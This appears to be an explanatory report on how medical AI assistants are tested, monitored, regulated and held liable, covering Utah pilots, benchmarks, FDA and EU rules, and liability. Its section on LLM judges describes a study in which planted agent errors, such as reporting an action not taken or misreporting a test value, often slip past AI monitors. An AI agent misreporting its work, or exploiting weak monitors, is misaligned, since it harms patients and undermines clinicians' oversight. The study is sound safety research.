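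A small first phase can't rule out rare harm. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that physicians will at first review renewals for 250 patients. Even if none of those renewals were dangerous, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, physicians would have to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The state should therefore base the size of its random samples on the rarest harm it wants to detect.

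In October, Utah approved three more pilots, covering prescription refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually run without human review. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no clinician has already judged that the drug suits the patient. Utah should therefore reduce supervision of the acne pilot only if that pilot's own results justify it, whatever the results for renewals.

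## How should the assistants be tested and monitored?

Developers should test an assistant in stages, from written questions to trials with patients, and keep checking it after release, because each stage misses failures that another can reveal. Most large tests now rely on LLM judges, which detect wrong actions and statements fairly well when given the underlying record, but detect omissions poorly.

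| Stage | Can establish | Can't establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions | That the model knows textbook medicine | Whether it can find the relevant facts in a record |
| Graded conversations | How good its written replies are | What people do after reading them |
| Simulated records | Whether it looks up the right data and takes the right steps | How it copes with real, untidy records |
| Silent running | How it performs on a hospital's own patients | How clinicians and patients respond to it |
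| Trials | Whether care or health improves | Rare harms, or the effects of later versions |
| Surveillance after release | Rare harms and changes over time | What would have happened without it |

### Exams and graded conversations

Exam questions can still rule out a weak model, but they no longer distinguish between the best ones. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

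HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, grades free-text replies instead. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 scenarios and 48,000 grading criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. One criterion might be that the reply tells the user to call an ambulance. GPT-4.1 was used to grade each reply against the criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, which applies the same idea to clinicians' questions, with 525 cases and criteria that physicians developed for each one.

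OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores out of 100:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult cases) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where random variation hides any real difference between the best models, and recommends the Professional version instead.

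HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, because a long reply has more chances to meet a criterion. A reply loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gains points if it is shorter than 2,000. GPT-5.5's replies averaged 3,818 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8.

A reply can meet most of its criteria and still miss the most important one, so a score of 64.7 doesn't mean that 64.7% of the replies were safe. OpenAI also designed the test and ran it on its own models. It had to correct GPT-6 Astra's scores 19 days after publishing the system card because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Independent reruns would make such mistakes easier to catch.

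A model's replies can also be rated higher than doctors' replies without helping patients more. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians with internet access and unlimited time wrote replies to health conversations, and a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than theirs. The panel judged the text, but much of the loss in the Oxford trial occurred between the model's reply and the user's decision.

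### Tests on records

Tests on simulated records can show whether an assistant finds the facts it needs. In PhysicianBench, another test that *InclusionMed* describes, an agent looks up information in a simulated record system, takes the required actions and documents them. It passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint, and the 100 cases have 670 checkpoints, an average of 6.7 each. If an agent passed each checkpoint 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass only about half the cases (0.9^6.7 ≈ 0.49). This strict standard makes sense because a single error, such as choosing the wrong patient, can make an otherwise correct prescription dangerous.

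Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* is an independent test on long, fragmented medical records. An answer passes only if it is complete and contains nothing that contradicts the record. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passes 43.9% of the time.

Other models fail in different ways. GPT-6.2 Sol has the highest accuracy, at 98.9%, but its pass rate is no higher than that of the models tied for second place, at 41.7%. More than half of its answers must therefore be accurate but incomplete. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives complete answers most often (64.8%) but passes only 41.7% of the time, so almost a quarter of its answers are complete but contradict the record somewhere. A hospital that compared models on accuracy alone could choose one whose answers are often incomplete. The tasks resemble reviewing insurance and healthcare claims, so the rates may differ for medical advice.

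PatientAgentBench also simulates the patient, so it can test whether an assistant asks questions before it acts.

### Silent running and trials

Before clinicians rely on an assistant, a hospital can run it silently beside normal care. The assistant reads each new patient's record and writes advice that nobody treating the patient sees. Reviewers later compare the advice with what the clinicians did and what happened to the patient. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* places this step between tests on past cases and randomised trials.

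Silent running avoids a common flaw in tests on past cases, which can include information that arrived later. For example, if the model is supposed to recognise sepsis, the record may show that a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, which gives away the answer. Silent running includes the hospital's unclear cases as well as its textbook ones. It would show how many alerts staff would have to handle and whether yesterday's potassium result reaches the software.

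Silent running can't show whether anyone would act on the advice. At first, clinicians at Penda who could see the red alerts left as many unresolved as those who couldn't. Silent running is also a poor fit for patient-facing chatbots, because a conversation can't continue unless the patient sees the replies.

While a hospital tests the assistant without showing clinicians its advice, it also needs a rule for when to alert them. If the assistant flags the invented patient's potassium of 6.2 and no clinician has acted on it, a reviewer who reads the alert a month later will be too late to help her. Someone outside the treating team should check the most serious alerts every day. After this silent testing, trials can measure whether clinicians and patients benefit when clinicians see the advice.

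### Can one model grade another?

Large tests use LLM judges because having human experts grade every answer takes more time and money. The primer recommends using the same judge throughout a study, choosing one from a different model family than the models it grades, and having people check a sample of its grades. The judge also needs the right evidence to grade answers accurately.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested this in November by planting errors in correct runs from MedAgentBench, a simulated record system in which AI agents look up results and order drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri made 416 altered copies, each with one error, from 193 correct runs, 56 of which were scripted. Six downloadable models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

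The main measure is how much more often a judge flags a faulty run than its correct original, because a judge that flagged every run would catch every error. The ranges below come from giving the judges different instructions, and the last column covers errors that did not change the agent's final answer.

| What the judge saw | Correct runs flagged | Extra flagging of faulty runs (percentage points) |
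| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer only | 54–56% | −1 |
| Plus the agent's actions | 39–44% | 46–49 |
| Plus the data the record system returned | 7% | 81 |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 6–8% | 80–83 |

Judges that saw only the final answer flagged up to 56% of correct runs and were no more likely to flag faulty ones. Most of the improvement in their performance came from showing them the agent's actions and the data from the patient's record.

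The agent's reasoning did not help judges overall, and it made them 18 points worse at detecting misreported values, such as a wrong test result. This may be because a plausible explanation makes a wrong number look right. Some judges also noticed errors but let them pass. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, the explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

Ghafouri also compared the judges with the benchmark's own grader, which has reference answers, and with a rule-based checker that reads the full record. The table shows what share of each error type each method caught.

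| Error | Runs | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
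| Action reported but not taken | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs in which an agent skipped a laboratory check, because the final order was still correct. An agent that orders potassium without looking up the patient's level may be right by luck. The same order could kill the invented patient, whose potassium is already 6.2.

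Together, the checker and a majority of the judges caught 97% of the errors without using the reference answers. The 3% they missed must all be misreported values, roughly a dozen of the 60, because one of the two methods caught all the errors of every other type.

The 97% is probably optimistic, because Ghafouri designed both the errors and the checker's rules, and used short tasks and one simulated system. The test also can't measure how often the checker raises false alarms, because the only correct runs it included had already passed the checker. Even so, fixed rules are good at confirming that a required step took place, and a language model can recognise errors that nobody wrote a rule for.

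Adding more judges helped much less, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. All six together scored 0.85 on the main measure, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge. Medical training didn't guarantee better judging. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma model, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught them all.

A judge that works well in a balanced test can still overwhelm reviewers with false warnings in practice. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real if 1% of runs contained an error, and 63% if 5% did.

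### Why judges miss what isn't there

A judge can check a false statement by comparing it with the source, but to find an omission the judge has to work out what the text should have included, decide whether it matters and search the whole text for it.

In August, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges detect omissions as well as they detect added or altered facts, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They used AI-style notes of medical consultations, but an assistant's summary of a record poses the same problem. They took notes they had checked against the transcript, then removed one fact in 293 cases and added or altered one in 202. Eight versions of a judge scored each flawed note and its original. Counting ties as half, they ranked the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one had been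 removed. Random guessing would give 50%.

In practice, a judge gets one note and no perfect version to compare it with. The first two rows show the best of the eight judges for each type of answer. The other two rows show methods that list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each appears in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
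| Judge gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Judge answers yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, then check each separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Rewording the question or asking the judge eight times mostly changed how readily it flagged notes of either kind. Listing the facts works better because it replaces "Is anything missing?" with specific questions, such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" But even the better of the two methods missed 63% of the omissions. Both usually failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but restated elsewhere in the note.

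The exact rates may not apply to other judges. A judge from the Gemini family caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. The main tests also did not let judges reason before answering. The researchers set the flagging rules for the two listing methods after seeing the results, and they run a judge of this kind commercially. Still, the gap in detection between omissions and other errors appeared in both model families.

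This finding is compatible with Ghafouri's result, in which the judges caught 95% of skipped laboratory checks, because those runs were short and one missing step is easier to notice among a few actions than one missing fact among dozens. NOHARM avoids much of the problem by giving its judge a list of the actions that physicians considered necessary.

Making such a list takes more care than copying what a doctor wrote. Fox and colleagues examined 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that researchers often use as answer keys. Every note differed from its transcript in some important way, and missing facts were the most common problem. A judge that treats such a note as the correct answer would not penalize an assistant for leaving out the same facts.

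### How many cases are enough?

If an assistant causes no severe harm in 300 test cases, its true rate of severe harm could still be about 1%, or 10,000 people in a service with a million users. When the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no severe harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three, and for 300 cases 3/*n* is 1%.

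Testers would need about 30,000 cases without a severe harm to rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence. Few trials are that large, so the rarest harms will usually appear only after release.

The rule also assumes that reviewers would recognise every harm. If they find only a share *s* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *s*). For example, if the harms are all omissions and the reviewers use the best method from the table above, which catches 36.9%, finding none in 300 cases would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 2.7%.

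### What to record after release

A monitoring system has to connect the advice to what happened next. For the invented patient, a useful entry would contain:

| Record | Example | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | The exact model, instructions, search tools and source library | Shows which patients a fault could affect |
| Input | Her question and the parts of her record that reached the model | Shows whether the potassium result was missing or the model ignored it |
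| Advice | The full reply, including any warning | Lets reviewers look for omissions |
| Action | Whether she called a doctor, and whether the doctor changed her drugs | Separates bad advice from good advice that nobody followed |
| Outcome | Repeat test, hospital admission or death | Shows whether anyone came to harm |

The service needs the total number of conversations to calculate a rate of harm. Reviewers should read a random sample of conversations as well as those that software flags. They could also look for people who went to hospital within a few days of receiving reassuring advice. Products that connect to health records could do this with users' consent, though it would mean keeping more sensitive data.

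Recording the exact version is important because products change quickly while keeping the same name. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant to free users in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. Enrolling patients in Penda's randomised trial took longer than the time between those releases, so a model may no longer be available when the results of its trial are reported.

After an update, earlier findings about how busy clinicians respond to alerts will probably still hold, but an error rate may not. A maker should therefore rerun a fixed, private set of cases before releasing each update, including cases that earlier versions got wrong. It could also run the new version silently alongside the old one and have clinicians examine the cases where the two versions give different advice. Changes to the instructions, the search tools or the way software selects parts of the record need the same checks.

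Published figures from routine use are still scarce. Penda, Stanford and Utah have reported errors or disagreements from real care, but only for limited periods. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that automated monitors track possible factual errors in ChatGPT's health replies, and that the share of replies with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months.

That is a large improvement if the monitors are reliable, but OpenAI did not report the starting rate. A 71% fall could take the rate from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. With billions of health messages a week, even 0.29% would mean millions of flagged replies. OpenAI also did not report how many errors the monitors miss, and a check for factual errors may not catch omissions. The figure also does not measure what happened to the people who received the flagged replies.

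## Who regulates them and who answers for harm?

US law exempts much of the software that advises clinicians from medical-device rules, on the assumption that a clinician can check its advice. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, but in practice general-purpose chatbots have not had to go through device review either. It is also unsettled who pays when an assistant's advice harms someone.

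### The US test for clinicians' software

In the US, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In December 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software from this definition if it meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The table applies the conditions to an assistant that helps a doctor treat the invented patient with a potassium of 6.2.

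| Condition for exemption | In this patient's case |
| --- | --- |
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | It may read the result in her record, but not produce that result from the blood analyser's raw signal |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Her result, her list of drugs and a guideline all count |
| It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment | A list of options for her doctor passes, but advice sent to her does not |
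| The professional can review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on the software | Doubtful, because her case is urgent |

The condition about review is the hardest for a language model to meet. FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language what information their software needs, how they developed and tested it, and whether anything was missing from the patient's data. In one example, FDA treats software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram as a device, partly because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it considered or which facts most influenced the suggestions. An assistant that reads years of notes and gives a short, confident answer could fail for the same reason, even if it links to good guidelines.

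In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, presented at an FDA webinar, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that automation bias is the reason for this condition. The bias is stronger when clinicians have no time to consider anything else. FDA therefore treats software for critical, urgent decisions as a device, even if the software explains its recommendations well.

Software that warns a doctor that two drugs interact can be exempt from regulation as a device. But FDA lists software as a device if it uses a patient's symptoms, diagnosis and blood level of the heart drug digoxin to assess the risk of poisoning and recommend an antidote. By analogy, an assistant could probably tell a doctor that lisinopril and spironolactone both raise potassium without FDA review, but an alarm that a particular patient needs treatment today would probably make it a device. It makes sense to scrutinise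 urgent advice most closely, but this distinction also gives makers a reason to leave such alarms out.

The test also depends on whether clinicians can review the advice, not on whether they do. In the simulation of drafted replies to patients, the doctors could reread the patient's message, but most of them still missed each error.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software on January 6 and reissued the replacement with a minor correction on January 29. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. FDA still considers such software a device, but no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). For example, software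 may now recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

This is sensible, because adding a second-best option just to avoid regulation would make the advice worse. It is harder to apply to a general assistant, whose maker can't know in advance which questions have only one appropriate answer.

The FDA also now considers urgency under the condition about review instead of the condition about judgment. The new leniency covers only the condition about judgment, so urgent software remains regulated. For example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can benefit from it, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

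Makers of patient-facing assistants gained little from the revision. In an earlier draft, FDA had said it would be lenient toward some low-risk software for patients, but it dropped that policy in 2022, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). The 2026 version refers these makers to FDA's other policies. FDA withdrew one of those, a guidance document on the clinical evaluation of software, on January 7, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The version reissued three weeks later still lists it as existing policy.

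### Patient-facing assistants and their disclaimers

The FDA holds that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Yet MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the agency's purview, and that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) cites a viewpoint in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argued that general-purpose language models are probably medical devices and remain largely unregulated.

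Intended use explains much of this gap. A statement that a product is "not for diagnosis or treatment" is evidence of what its maker intends, but it isn't conclusive. FDA regulations also let the agency consider the maker's other statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 guidance, warns that marketing still affects a product's status.

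The statement is therefore more convincing for a chatbot that explains what potassium does than for one that connects to a patient's record and advertises help with her symptoms. FDA has not made clear where it would draw the line between the two.

### What FDA may do next

On August 18, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes to judge risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it does not specify which functions are devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Formal policy could take years. After a similar 2019 paper on AI devices, FDA published an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

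One proposal would assess these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. That would be a poor exchange for patients if the monitoring relied on LLM judges, which still miss most omissions in long notes.

The web page for FDA's paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. States, not FDA, license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

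FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two measures of risk but wants FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). That definition is the main point in dispute for patient-facing assistants.

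### State laws and lawsuits

States can act without the FDA because they regulate the health professions and enforce their own consumer laws. California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits AI developers and operators from using titles, phrases or design features that imply a licensed person is providing the care or advice. A company could break this law by presenting its chatbot as a doctor, but not merely because an accurately labeled chatbot gave bad advice.

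Other states limit how professionals use AI. In Texas, clinicians may use AI to help diagnose patients from their records, but S.B. 1188 requires them to review the records the AI creates and tell patients they are using it. A Maine law of April 2026 bars mental health professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions or to interact with patients independently, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

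These laws do little for someone using a consumer assistant alone. In its *AI Compliance Chart for Businesses* (2025), the law firm Knobbe Martens considers a wearable device whose AI answers health questions and makes recommendations. It concludes that Utah's existing disclosure law probably doesn't apply, because nobody in a regulated occupation provides the service. Utah's draft clinical AI bill of November 24, 2026 also addresses disclosure and responsibility, but it has no legal force unless lawmakers pass it.

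The American Legislative Exchange Council writes model bills for state lawmakers. Its *Clinical AI Services Act* would not cover software merely because it advises a licensed provider who remains responsible for the decision. Like FDA's exemption, this exclusion assumes that the provider's review is a real safeguard.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and their complaints cite dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. Because the central allegation is about how OpenAI presented ChatGPT, the states may not need to prove that it is a medical device. But the suits also cover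 delusions, suicide and violence, so their outcome may not clarify what an assistant must do with a patient's test results.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Its Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 26, 2021. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

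In the 2017 *Snitem* case, decided under earlier rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. An interaction warning that is exempt in the US can therefore be regulated in the EU. The maker's stated purpose matters in the EU too, but the current regulation counts promotional material as well as instructions, so a disclaimer doesn't cancel out claims made in an advertisement.

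Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required AI providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Stricter duties for AI in medical devices, such as risk management and human oversight, do not apply yet. They were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay of up to a year.

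Great Britain still uses an amended version of its Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model adapted for medical purposes probably is one. Since June 16, 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

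### Privacy of uploaded records

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors can do with a patient's record. It generally doesn't cover the copy a patient sends to a consumer assistant, unless the company providing the assistant is acting for one of those organisations. HIPAA can therefore apply to a model in a hospital's product but not to the same model in a consumer product.

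Other rules apply to the consumer version. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users if someone obtains their data without permission. Some states, including Washington with its My Health My Data Act, go further. In the EU and the UK, data protection law covers health data regardless of who holds it, and a consumer app will usually need the user's explicit consent.

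### Who might be liable

A patient harmed by bad advice might sue the developer, the health system, the clinician or all three. *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) describes this area of law as complex and still evolving, so the table shows only where a claim would most naturally begin.

| What went wrong | Likely defendant | Main question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A consumer assistant tells the patient her potassium is nothing to worry about | Developer | Was the product defective, or the marketing misleading? |
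| The hospital's software never gives the result to the assistant | Health system or software supplier | Did they test and maintain the connection with reasonable care? |
| The assistant flags the result and the doctor dismisses the warning | Doctor and employer | Would a reasonable doctor have acted? |
| The assistant's summary omits the result and the doctor relies on it | Any of them | Would a reasonable doctor have opened the full record? |

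In the US, a patient who sues a clinician or hospital usually has to prove carelessness. A claim against the developer may rest on product liability, but courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The developer can also argue that the clinician's decision caused the harm. That defence isn't available when no clinician was involved, as in some of the private suits over ChatGPT's advice.

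The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make claims against developers easier. It explicitly includes software and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

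### Should clinicians answer for errors they had no time to catch?

A result omitted from a summary is the hardest error to catch, because the clinician has to check the summary against the full notes to find it. In Google's study of health records, the full notes had a median length of about 6,000 words. A doctor reading 240 words a minute would need about 25 minutes to read them, which is longer than many appointments. OpenAI's terms for its Epic connection make the clinician responsible for this check.

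Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes a "no-win" position in which doctors are accountable for decisions based on tools they may not fully understand. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, raised a similar objection to a federal rule on discrimination by algorithms, complaining that "you, solely the clinician, are liable now", according to Law360.

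Negligence law in principle already protects a doctor who misses something that no reasonable doctor would have caught in the time available. But the doctor may still face a long lawsuit, and jurors who have been shown the one line that was missed may find it hard to imagine overlooking it. If the doctor wins, the patient can get compensation only through a valid claim against someone else.

The argument for holding clinicians responsible is that they choose whether to rely on the advice and can question and examine the patient, which the developer can't. When the US health department proposed the discrimination rule, it argued that providers remain responsible for their actions even if they did not design the algorithm or don't know how it works, according to an article posted by AAPM, an association of medical physicists. Clinicians would have less reason to check the advice if they were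 never liable, and developers who were always liable might withdraw useful tools or make them so cautious that they sent far too many people to hospital.

Clinicians should be held responsible for errors they had a fair chance to catch, but not for every error. A doctor who ignores a potassium of 6.2 on the screen, for example, should not be able to blame the software. The hospital and the developer should each answer for errors that follow from their own choices. The hospital decides how many AI outputs each clinician must review and how much time to allow, and the developer is better placed to measure how often the assistant leaves things out.

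Developers have an incentive to cite clinician review both to stay outside FDA's device rules and to blame the clinician in court for not checking. Both arguments fail if clinicians can't feasibly do the review, so courts and regulators should ask how long a proper check takes.

The case for holding the developer responsible is stronger when an assistant works with little or no review. Utah's prescription pilot includes contractual malpractice cover for the AI's decisions, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. Legal scholar Nicholson Price wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Such tests would also give courts a measure of how safe the product was without a clinician to correct it.
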